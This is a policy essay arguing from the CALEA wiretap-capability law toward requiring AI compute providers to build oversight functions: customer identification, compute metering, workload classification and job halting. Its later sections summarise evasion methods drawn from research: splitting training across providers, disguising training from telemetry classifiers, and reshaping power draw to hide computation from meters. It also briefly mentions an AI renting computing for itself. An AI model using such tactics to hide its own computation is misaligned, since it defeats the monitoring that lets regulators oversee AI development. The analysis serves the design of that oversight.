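# CALEA as a Model for Requiring AI Compute Providers to Build Oversight Capabilities

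## What CALEA is and what compute providers do

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which became law on October 25, 1994, is a United States statute that requires telephone carriers to design their networks so that police and federal agents can carry out lawful wiretaps. Carriers already had to help with a wiretap when a court ordered them to. CALEA also required them to have the technical means ready in advance, even if no order ever came. This is a capability mandate, a legal duty to have the technical ability to fulfill a lawful request before anyone makes one.

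Some AI policy researchers have proposed legal duties for compute providers, the companies that operate large numbers of AI chips and let others run work on them. CALEA is a natural precedent for judging these proposals because Congress, the telephone industry and the FBI have had three decades to discover its problems.

### Wiretaps before and after the digital switch

Into the 1970s, a pair of copper wires ran from each subscriber's telephone to the phone company's central office, where a switch connected one line to another. Everything the subscriber said, heard or dialled travelled along those wires. An officer with a court order fixed alligator clips to the wire terminals and listened. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, describes the method as simple and inexpensive. It worked much the same way everywhere because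 AT&T ran most of the national system and set the standards for the rest.

That uniformity ended in 1984, when an antitrust settlement separated AT&T from its regional companies. New carriers and services multiplied, and computers took over switching. Nearly half of the major telephone companies' switches were digital in 1989, and 80 percent were by 1993.

Call forwarding is the clearest example of why this mattered. After a subscriber dials a code and a second number, the switch sends incoming calls to that number. The conversation never reaches the subscriber's own line, so a wiretap clipped to that line picks up nothing. With speed dialling, the subscriber presses one or two digits and the switch looks up the full number in a stored list, which the subscriber can change. An officer listening on the line hears the short code but cannot tell from it whom the suspect is calling. Some digital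 lines also carried dialling signals on a separate channel from the voices, and one business line could carry 23 calls at once. Analogue wiretapping techniques did not work on these lines.

Cellular phones had no wire to tap, so the practical place to intercept a call was the mobile switching centre, the computer that links a carrier's radio antennas to the rest of the telephone network. Each centre had a limited number of ports that investigators could use. Manufacturers had planned for growth in subscribers but not for police demand, and some switches had no physical room for more ports. A moving caller could also pass from one company's switch to another's during a call.

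Edwards (1994), in *Electronic Surveillance*, testimony to Congress for its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reported that agencies could still conduct most court-approved wiretaps, but that they faced delays and sometimes did not pursue an order. An association of police technicians told the audit agency that police had no means of intercepting cellular phones until almost two years after the phones arrived.

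### The 183 instances

In March 1994, FBI director Louis Freeh testified that an informal survey of federal, state and local agencies had found 91 incidents of the problem. Some people still doubted that the problem existed, so the FBI went back to the agencies, and in April it gave Congress details of 183 incidents, including the first 91. The counts below come from the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). The explanations mostly follow *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), a later audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

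| Kind of problem | Instances | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular port capacity | 54 | The system could not support enough intercepts at once |
| Dialled digits | 33 | The provider could not capture digits at the same time as the audio |
| Speed dialling, voice dialling, call waiting | 20 | The provider could not deliver the number actually dialled |
| Voice mail | 12 | The provider could not give access to calls forwarded to voice mail, or to stored messages |
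| Call forwarding | 10 | The provider could not deliver the number actually dialled |
| Cellular long distance | 4 | The provider could not intercept long-distance calls to or from the target |
| Direct inward dialling | 4 | The provider could not separate the target from other customers on a shared group of lines |
| Digital Centrex | 4 | The provider could not isolate the target inside a business phone system run on the carrier's switch |
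| Other | 42 | Various, including call-back features and failures to trace incoming callers |
| Total | 183 | |

Freeh claimed that technology had kept agencies from "fully implementing" their orders in these 183 cases, not that every case was a blocked wiretap. The count included orders for dialled numbers as well as for conversations, and in some cases investigators presumably got the audio but missed the digits.

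The largest group, 54 of the 183 cases, involved a shortage of ports. In these cases the switch could carry out interceptions, just not enough of them, whereas other cases involved features that defeated interception. Port shortages made up a much smaller share of the March survey, at 11 percent of 91 incidents, or about ten. If the FBI sorted both batches the same way, most of the port cases turned up only on the second request.

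Outsiders could not check any of this, because the FBI provided the details on the understanding that Congress would not publish them. The published table gives neither the period covered nor the number of orders that went smoothly. The list is decent evidence that the problems were real and varied, but it gives little indication of how common they were. The industry's concession probably deserves more weight. When Senator Patrick Leahy asked Roy Neel, president of the telephone companies' trade association, whether police would soon lose much of their ability to wiretap, Neel conceded that this was "probably true" for some of the newer services.

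Carriers and the FBI had already set up a joint committee in 1993 to work on solutions, but participation was voluntary and nobody had to follow its recommendations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that companies would not spend money on the problem unless a law held their competitors to the same requirements.

In 1970 a federal appeals court held that the FBI could not compel a telephone company to help with an authorised wiretap. Within about two months, Congress passed an amendment that let judges direct providers to give the "technical assistance necessary" for an interception, at the government's expense. But the House Judiciary Committee pointed out that no court had ever decided whether a company also had to design its systems to make such assistance possible, a duty that CALEA then imposed on carriers.

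### The two kinds of court order

CALEA gives the police no new power to listen to anyone. Investigators still need an order under another law, and in criminal cases there are two kinds of order.

A wiretap warrant lets investigators hear the conversation itself. Judge Tatel (2000) summarised the test for granting one in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, a federal appeals ruling on CALEA. The judge issuing the warrant must find probable cause to believe that a person is committing, has committed or is about to commit one of a list of specified crimes, that the tap will pick up communications about that crime, and that the line is either used for the crime or commonly used by the suspect. Ordinary investigative methods must have failed, or look too dangerous or unlikely to succeed. Warrants normally last 30 days, and a judge can extend them. The judge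 also issues a second order to the carrier, specifying the numbers to intercept and the help to provide, and the carrier's technical ability matters at this point.

Wiretap warrants are fairly rare. Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, with each group approving about half, according to the judiciary's announcement of the *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). That was 24 percent fewer than in 2024. The count excludes foreign intelligence surveillance, which is ordered under a separate statute but also uses the capabilities CALEA requires.

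A pen register order is much easier to get. A pen register records the numbers a telephone calls, and a trap and trace device records the numbers that call it. To get one of these orders, a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of an order for a pen register* (2023), the court "shall" then enter the order, so the judge does not weigh the underlying evidence. The standard is low because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, does not protect the telephone numbers people dial.

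Because the two standards differ, someone has to separate the content of conversations from the phone numbers. This was easy on an analogue line. The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* explains that it is harder with internet traffic because the network breaks a message into packets, each containing a piece of the content and a header showing where the packet came from and where it is going. A carrier that hands over whole packets under a pen register order therefore also hands over the conversation.

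### Who does what under CALEA

CALEA's central duty falls on carriers, which must be able to isolate a target's communications and call-identifying information (signalling data showing a communication's origin, direction, destination or termination) and deliver both to the government unobtrusively. Carriers depend on their switch manufacturers, which must supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge. Four firms made most of the electronic switches in American networks in the mid-1990s, so a software change at one of them could reach a large part of the country.

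Under CALEA, the Attorney General represents law enforcement at every level of government. The Attorney General's duties include estimating how many simultaneous intercepts agencies will need, paying certain carrier costs and suing carriers that do not comply. In February 1995 the Attorney General delegated management of CALEA to the FBI, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI, which wanted the wiretaps, thus also ran the programme that defined what carriers had to build. The telephone industry and privacy groups soon accused it of asking for too much.

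Industry standards bodies, chiefly the Telecommunications Industry Association, turn the statute's general language into specifications engineers can build to. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates telephone and broadcast companies, can fix a deficient standard when someone petitions it to. It also decides which companies count as carriers, and in 2005 it extended the category to broadband providers and some internet telephone services. Courts issue the surveillance orders and review the FCC's decisions. They can also order a carrier to comply with the statute and fine it up to $10,000 a day.

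### How AI developers get computing power

Developers build and run large AI models on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre GPUs. A training run is the job that produces a model. Software feeds data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Training the largest models keeps thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question.

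The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. If 10,000 accelerators each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the run uses 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who knows how many accelerators a customer used, how many operations per second each sustained and how long they ran can calculate this total without seeing the model.

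Few developers can afford to build a site for that many chips. Many instead rent them through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The developer signs a contract for a number of accelerators over some period, and the provider assigns the machines, storage and networking. The developer then loads its own data and software and starts the job, while the provider keeps the hardware running and bills for its use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) distinguishes IaaS from paying for access to a model that somebody else has built. Customers who pay for model access send requests and get answers back, but have no general-purpose hardware to train on.

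A developer can also own its data centre, with no outside company between it and the chips, or lease floor space in someone else's, which is called colocation. In colocation, the landlord supplies the building, electricity, cooling and physical security, and the tenant brings and operates its own accelerators. The arrangement matters for oversight because it affects what the outside company knows. A cloud company knows how many accelerators a customer has and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. A colocation landlord knows who the tenant is and how much power the equipment draws, but ordinarily cannot log in to the machines.

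Heim and colleagues give several reasons for regulators to look at compute providers. Developers of the most advanced models need so much computing power that they must use a small number of very large facilities, so a rule aimed at those facilities can leave ordinary cloud customers alone. Regulators otherwise depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. Compute providers already collect billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. Governments have used private companies in this way before. Banks verify their customers' identities and keep records to help stop money laundering, and airlines check passengers and deny boarding to some.

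One weakness is that many leading AI developers are compute providers or work closely with one. In 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. They would apply the same rules to companies that supply their own computing power, so that none could avoid them by calling the work internal. That formally closes the loophole, but a company reporting on its own use is not an independent check, which removes much of the appeal of using an intermediary.

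CALEA required telephone carriers to build a technical capability in advance, while other laws determined when the government could use it. The question is whether Congress could sensibly use the same approach to make compute providers build oversight capabilities, and which parts of CALEA's design it should copy, change or avoid.

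## The duty to build a capability, and the argument for imposing it on compute providers

CALEA's central duty is in section 103, titled "Assistance capability requirements" in the U.S. Code. A carrier must "ensure that its equipment, facilities, or services" are "capable of" four things. The duty concerns what the equipment can do, so a small carrier that never receives a wiretap order can still break the law by running a switch that could not carry one out.

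### The four functions in section 103

The carrier must be able to isolate the content of a target's communications and let the government intercept only that content. The interception must happen during transmission, or later if the government accepts a delay.

The carrier must also be able to isolate call-identifying information that is "reasonably available" to it. Investigators must be able to get this information before, during or immediately after the call, in a form that lets them match it to that call. If they have only a pen register order, the carrier must leave out anything that would reveal the subscriber's location, except what can be inferred from the telephone number.

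The carrier must then deliver what it has isolated in a format that the government can send over its own lines to a location off the carrier's premises, so that agents can listen from their own offices.

Finally, the carrier must do all this unobtrusively and with as little interference as possible to the subscriber's service. It must also protect the privacy of communications that the order does not cover and keep the government's interception secret. Privacy is therefore part of the required capability. On the text alone, a system that gives the police everything and relies on them to delete the excess fails section 103.

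Section 103 also requires a mobile company to be able to tell the government which company has picked up a target's communications when the target leaves its service area during a wiretap. Carriers had four years, until October 25, 1998, to comply.

### Capacity, manufacturers and courts

Congress addressed the port shortages in section 104, titled *Notices of capacity requirements* in the U.S. Code. The section required the Attorney General to publish the number of intercepts agencies might run at the same time by October 1998, and the maximum they might run at the same time after that. If a notice gave 20 and 50 for an area, carriers there would have to be able to handle 20 simultaneous intercepts by the deadline and expand to 50 if agencies needed them.

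A carrier whose systems lacked the required capacity had 180 days to tell the Attorney General, who could then agree to reimburse it for the upgrade. Until the Attorney General agreed, the law treated the carrier as compliant with the capacity duty. Such a carrier therefore had to upgrade only if the government agreed to pay.

Under section 106 of CALEA, equipment manufacturers must supply the features carriers need to comply "on a reasonably timely basis", and carriers must consult manufacturers about current and planned equipment. An equivalent law for AI would probably have to cover the companies that design accelerators, since a cloud company cannot easily add a function to a chip it buys ready-made.

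The government can enforce CALEA in court in two ways. A judge who has authorised surveillance and finds that the carrier does not meet CALEA's requirements can order the carrier to comply and its manufacturer to furnish the modifications. The Attorney General can also bring a civil suit, with no particular wiretap pending. In both situations, section 108 (*Enforcement orders* in the U.S. Code) requires the judge to make two findings. The first is that the police have no reasonable alternative, such as another technology or another carrier's facilities. The second is that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the company had acted in time, which stops a carrier from benefiting from its own delay.

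The fine of up to $10,000 a day starts only after the court issues its order, or on a later date that the court chooses, so a carrier that had ignored CALEA for years would owe nothing for those years. The fine is also small for a large AI developer or cloud company. Ninety days of fines come to at most $900,000, while the customers Heim and colleagues have in mind run workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. By contrast, the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a 2026 bill under which an AI company could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day for denying the National Security Agency required access to a model.

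### Capability mandates and their neighbours

Several familiar duties resemble a capability mandate, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by when the company breaks the law.

| Duty | What the company must do | When it is in breach | Example for a compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mandate | Be able to do a specified thing if lawfully asked | When it lacks the ability, even if nobody has asked | Being able to total one customer's computing within a day |
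| Order to assist | Help in one case | When it fails to help in that case | Copying one suspect's stored files for a court |
| Duty to report | Tell the government about specified events | When an event occurs and it stays silent | Reporting each training run above a set size |
| Duty to keep records | Store specified information for a set time | When the records are missing | Keeping customers' payment details for five years |
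| Licence | Get permission before operating or selling | When it goes ahead without permission | Applying before renting accelerators to foreign customers |
| Liability for customers | Pay for harm that customers cause | When harm occurs and the legal test for fault, if any, is met | Compensating the victims of a cyberattack run on its machines |

The line between a capability mandate and an order to assist is blurry when the assistance requires building something. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI obtained an order in 2016 under the All Writs Act, an old and very general statute about court orders. As the National Law Review recounts, the order required Apple to write a custom operating system that would get around the protections on the attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI bought a tool from another company and dropped the case before a court could rule.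 This was still an order to assist, because it came after the event and concerned one phone. But it shows that without a capability mandate, the government may try to get a new capability built through an order meant for a single case, even though it is unclear whether such an order is lawful.

In 1994 Congress kept the duty to build a wiretap capability separate from the duty to assist with a particular wiretap. It added a sentence to the wiretap statute's provision on court orders, under which an order "may also be issued" to enforce CALEA's requirements. A judge can thus issue a capability order in addition to any other order in the case.

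A reporting duty can be weak if providers lack the capability to detect what they must report. Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material that they discover, but Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring* that an appeals court distinguished this duty from a law compelling them to search for it. Lu reads the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule for cloud companies as similar. A provider would have had to report when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential for malicious use, but it would not have had to monitor anyone, so a provider that measured very little would have had little to report.

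At least one proposal before Congress, the Chip Security Act, combines a required capability with a reporting duty. Introduced in May 2025, the bill would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location before the chips go abroad. It would also require exporters to report credible information that a chip is somewhere its licence does not allow. Shao (2026) calls the bill well-intentioned but poorly framed, objecting to its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms. The bill also differs from CALEA on authorisation. The Secretary of Commerce could verify a chip's location in any manner the Secretary thought appropriate, whereas the capabilities CALEA requires can be used only with a court order or other lawful authorisation.

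### Three orders to a cloud company

An agency that tells a cloud company to hand over a customer's billing records is giving an order to assist, because the company already has the records and doesn't need to build anything. A statute that made every provider submit such records each quarter would create a duty to report. It would be a capability mandate only if it also governed what the billing system must be able to do, for instance by requiring it to break down accelerator-hours by customer and date on request.

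A law requiring a compute provider to be able to halt any customer's job within an hour would be a capability mandate. The provider would have to know which machines a job is using, have a way of stopping them, and keep someone on call who can act. It would be in breach if it could not do this, even if no regulator ever wanted a job halted. An order to stop a particular job would be a separate matter and would need its own legal basis. Drafters would also have to decide how many jobs the provider must be able to stop at once, a capacity question that section 104 of CALEA addresses for wiretaps. The analogy with wiretapping is weaker in one respect, because a wiretap is supposed to go unnoticed and a customer will notice that a training run has stopped.

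In the last case, the government tells the company to refuse certain customers, which resembles a licensing rule. The company breaks the rule by serving a prohibited customer, regardless of how good its systems are. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by May 2026, would allow such rules by treating remote use of controlled chips as an export. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects that providers would then have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed.

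A company cannot refuse a customer it cannot identify, so such a ban pushes it towards know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify and record customers' identities. KYC is the duty people have most often proposed for compute providers, but it is not quite a capability mandate either. A provider routinely checks every covered customer, while a CALEA function is used only when an order arrives.

### Who wants oversight at the compute layer

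Some of the early support for know-your-customer rules in cloud computing came from industry. In 2023 Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* reported that OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had been advocating such rules, and Microsoft had proposed them too. Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, arguing that regulating access to rented computing is more precise than limiting chip sales because the government can control the quantity of computing and suspend access at any time.

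Heim and colleagues described four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems against theft and attack, keeping records of who uses how much computing, verifying facts about customers and their work, and enforcing rules by restricting access. The last two come closest to a CALEA-style duty. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that is behaving uncontrollably, which a provider could hardly do at short notice without preparation. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) also favour enforcing AI rules through computing power and consider politics a bigger obstacle than technology.

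In 2023, the newsletter Interconnected supported regulating clouds like banks, partly because the United States has more than 4,000 banks and only a handful of clouds that matter for AI. But it doubted that regulators could set a workable computing threshold, because training costs keep falling and a blacklisted organisation may matter even if it runs a tiny job. It also warned that compliance duties would entrench the largest providers. Some of the firms asking for regulation stood to gain from it, which makes their support weaker evidence in its favour.

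Tan sets out the objection that foreign data centres may turn to Chinese chips if checking customers makes American ones more expensive to offer, and that foreign governments may resent American rules for data centres in their own countries. These arguments concern controls on Chinese access to computing, but they would apply to any duty attached to American chips abroad.

Other critics accept some oversight but object to particular functions. Lu thinks that Congress could probably require providers to report usage figures, but that forcing them to write tools for decrypting customers' data would probably violate the First Amendment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which an AT&T researcher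 found a major flaw in 1994. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, has stated its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports requiring location checks but distances itself from kill switches, replying that the bill could not be read as requiring one.

CALEA is almost absent from this debate, and nobody appears to have proposed it in print as a template for AI compute. Heim and colleagues draw on banks, airlines and laws that make communications companies retain data. Bernabei and colleagues look to the Apple dispute and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Lu's article on compute monitoring and encryption backdoors does not mention CALEA. The omission is a little odd, because CALEA is a precedent for making private companies build a function into their systems, whereas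 bank regulation is a precedent for checking and recording. CALEA's poor reputation among security specialists may be one reason for it. Schneier on Security's *Arguing Against CALEA* (2025) presents the case that the law's requirements have hardly changed in three decades, while the networks that implement them have become far easier to attack.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for a CALEA-style mandate therefore has to be pieced together. It starts from timing. CALEA gave carriers four years to prepare, whereas a large training run lasts weeks or months. If a provider began building a way to measure or halt such a run only when an order arrived, the run would probably be over before the work was done. Providers also have little reason to build these functions voluntarily while their competitors do not, which was the telephone companies' position before 1994. The rest of the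 argument needs seven premises:

1. **Useful oversight functions exist at this layer.** Compute providers can find out or do things that a regulator needs, such as measuring a training run or stopping one.
2. **Lawmakers can specify the functions without dictating design.** A statute can set the result, such as halting a job within an hour, and leave the method to engineers.
3. **Industry can write the standards.** Providers and chip designers can turn the statute's general terms into specifications that someone can build and test, as section 107 of CALEA invited the telephone industry to do.
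4. **The cost is bearable.** This includes the question that section 109 addressed for carriers, of how much the government should pay.
5. **The security risk is acceptable.** An intruder or a dishonest employee could misuse any built-in means of watching or stopping customers' work, and the benefits have to outweigh that danger.
6. **Congress can define the covered firms.** The definition has to catch the few sites where developers train the most advanced models, including sites that developers own, without sweeping in ordinary web hosting.
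7. **Lawful authority to use the functions exists, or Congress can create it.** CALEA could rely on wiretap statutes already in force, and a compute mandate needs some law to do the same job.

If all seven hold, Congress has a good case for requiring compute providers to build the functions in advance.

Some failures would be easier to repair than others. If industry could not agree on standards, an agency could write them, and if the cost were too high for small providers, Congress could exempt or subsidise them. There is no such remedy if the functions turn out to be useless or impossible to use lawfully. The argument may also hold for some functions and not others. Adding up accelerator-hours from billing data carries much less security risk than a remote switch that can stop a data centre, so a person could reasonably support requiring providers to build measurement but not shutdown.

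The premise about usefulness also requires a compute mandate to offer something that a direct order to the developer would not, such as a measurement that the developer cannot falsify or a way to stop a job when the developer refuses. Under section 108, a court cannot enforce CALEA if the police have another reasonable way to carry out the interception. The equivalent test for AI would be whether a regulator could get the same information, or stop the same job, by going straight to the developer.

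## Identifying customers and measuring what they compute

Most ideas about what compute providers could tell a regulator go back to two papers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim proposed that providers check and record customers' identities, watch for fraud, and report anyone who fits a high-risk profile set by the government. Their immediate concern was export control, because a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still rent one. A year later, Heim and colleagues built this scheme into their four roles for providers and examined what providers could technically do, partly by interviewing six of them.

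Two of those roles, keeping records and verifying facts, consist of identifying the customer, adding up the computing the customer uses (metering), and working out what kind of job the customer is running (workload classification). CALEA required carriers to provide call-identifying information only if it was "reasonably available" to them. A similar limit would still give an AI regulator access to a good deal of information, because providers already collect much of the relevant data for billing and maintenance. The table below mostly follows Heim and colleagues' survey.

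| Information | Use | Does the provider have it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Identity | Yes | Customers can give false details |
| Who ultimately owns or controls the customer | Identity | Often only if it investigates | Shell companies can hide the owner |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Metering | Yes, for billing | Shows nothing about the job itself |
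| Power use, traffic between machines | Metering and classification | Yes, for maintenance | Customers can alter the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Metering and classification | Some providers collect it | Same as above |
| Code, training data, settings | Detailed checks | No | Providers promise not to look |

### Who the customer is

A provider can match a name to a payment card fairly easily, but it is harder to find out who controls a company set up last month. Banks use "enhanced due diligence" for risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own or control a business. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same, since few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. Egan and Heim add that providers should make sure a genuine legal entity holds the account,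 because an AI system might try to rent computing for itself.

American providers have no general duty to identify their customers or measure what they compute, although the Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers in 2024. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, accepts that providers probably know something about their largest customers but calls this "informal awareness". A mandate would require providers to record the same facts about every large customer, so that a regulator could rely on the records.

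A compute provider can verify an account holder perfectly and still learn little about the people who use the finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers how know-your-customer duties would carry over from training to inference. A training customer is usually a large, identifiable company running a long job, whereas inference can involve a huge number of small requests, many generated by other software. The company serving the model may be neither its developer nor its user. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on people's privacy than recording that a company rented 16,000 chips.

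### Counting operations

Egan and Heim wanted to define large customers by total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves on average. It falls short of 100% partly because chips wait for data and for one another. Suppose a customer rents 16,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. The total is:

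16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5.184 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is a realistic size. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring training at Huawei Cloud, reports that the training run for Meta's Llama 3 405B used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days.

The bill tells the provider the number of chips, their type and the hours. It does not reveal utilisation, or the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Nvidia's A100, for example, has a peak of 156 trillion operations per second in a format that stands in for 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the 10¹⁵ in the example is a 16-bit peak and the other formats keep the same ratios, one and the same bill is consistent with any of these totals:

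| Utilisation | 32-bit substitute (half the peak) | 16-bit | 8-bit (twice the peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |

The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest. Published estimates have the same problem. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so their estimate implies a peak nearer 6.3 × 10¹⁴. A rule that counts operations would have to specify which peak rate to use.

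Providers can narrow the range by reading the counters on chips that record how many instructions they have executed, or by measuring the flow of data to and from a chip's memory, which indicates how much arithmetic it is doing. But a regulator may not need that precision. Assuming 100% utilisation and the fastest number format gives an upper bound on a customer's computation, and any customer whose upper bound is below the legal threshold needs no further attention.

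The total covers all the computing a customer does. A company with 16,000 chips for 60 days might train one large model, train several small ones, or spend the whole period answering users' questions. No single job can have used more computation than the total, but working out how much each job used requires workload classification.

The record can also be trusted only as far as the company keeping it, which is a problem when an AI developer runs its own data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether an inspector could instead rely on a power meter that the operator does not control. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so an operator can run its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

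In the worst case calculated for A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%. The bound fell to about 6% only with several additional checks, such as re-running the declared work. Electricity use alone is therefore a poor substitute for a trustworthy count of operations.

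### Customers who use several providers

Suppose the customer in the example divides its work equally among three providers. Each records about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and none has reason to think the total is 3.3 × 10²⁵. The customer could split the work by running parts of the job at the same time, or by training a model partway with one provider and moving it to the next. Banks call this tactic structuring when a customer breaks a large transaction into small ones to avoid a report.

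Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch most of this by pooling their records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the training of a leading model, that each knows its customers, and that all of them report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The reports could identify customers by number instead of name. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date. They count detection as successful if it can stretch a hidden run to three years or more.

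The plan depends heavily on identity checks. Usage figures from different providers can be combined only if every provider assigns the same identifier to the same customer, including its subsidiaries, so a developer that can open accounts under unconnected companies can keep its total use hidden. Providers would also have to report customers below the threshold, as GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends, because a developer can split its work across providers to stay under it. That extends reporting to companies that have done nothing notable. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of use as well as the total, since a customer using computing power fast enough to train a very large model can be noticed even if it leaves partway through.

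Because American providers compete with one another, Egan and Heim asked the government to explain what information providers could share without breaking antitrust law. A central body would avoid some of that difficulty. Neither direct sharing nor a central body would help much if developers learned to train large models across many small sites outside the big providers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that such training would be hard to detect from internet traffic and that the evader would probably have the advantage.

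### Telling training from other work

The easiest clue to what a customer is computing is the size of the job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that large training runs are distinctive because they occupy thousands of chips for many days. It rates size as a weak clue for treaty inspections, where a single operator controls the whole site and can split a large job into pieces that look innocent. A cloud company with many separate customers is better placed to use this clue, but it cannot tell from size alone whether a customer is training a model or serving one to millions of people.

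*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as an open question whether providers could reliably classify jobs from the data they already collect. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy on a dataset from an MIT computing cluster, but Heim and colleagues worried that a 5% error rate might be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

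The broadest experiment since then is by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200, and took readings once a second from the chips' built-in sensors, such as power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. None of these readings exposes the customer's code or data. Training made up 867 of the jobs, and they had deliberately disguised 421 of those. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not. It detected 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.06% of everything else as training.

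Even a 3% false alarm rate can make a large share of flags wrong. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs and 50 of them were training, those rates would produce about 49 correct flags and 29 wrong ones, so more than a third would be mistakes. The provider could probably reduce these errors by watching each job for days instead of 30 seconds and by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone. Still, a flag of this kind would justify asking the customer about the job, but it is much too weak to justify a penalty.

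Disguising the training lowered the classifier's accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the classifier's inner workings, then tested an improved classifier on disguises of this kind that it had not seen before. It detected between 43% and 87% of them. Training across several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% detected. This is encouraging because large models need thousands of chips, although the biggest machines in the study had eight.

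The result also assumes that nobody tampers with the readings, which is reasonable when the provider controls the underlying system and the customer only runs programs on it. The assumption is less reasonable when the customer rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system, or when the suspected company owns the hardware.

One way to identify a workload is to measure the chip's power draw from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw when the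 software updated the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, because this step mostly moves data around in memory. The experiment used only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to attach such a probe.

A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be more practical. During conventional training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, roughly once a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference, because the chips' power use peaks simultaneously during training.

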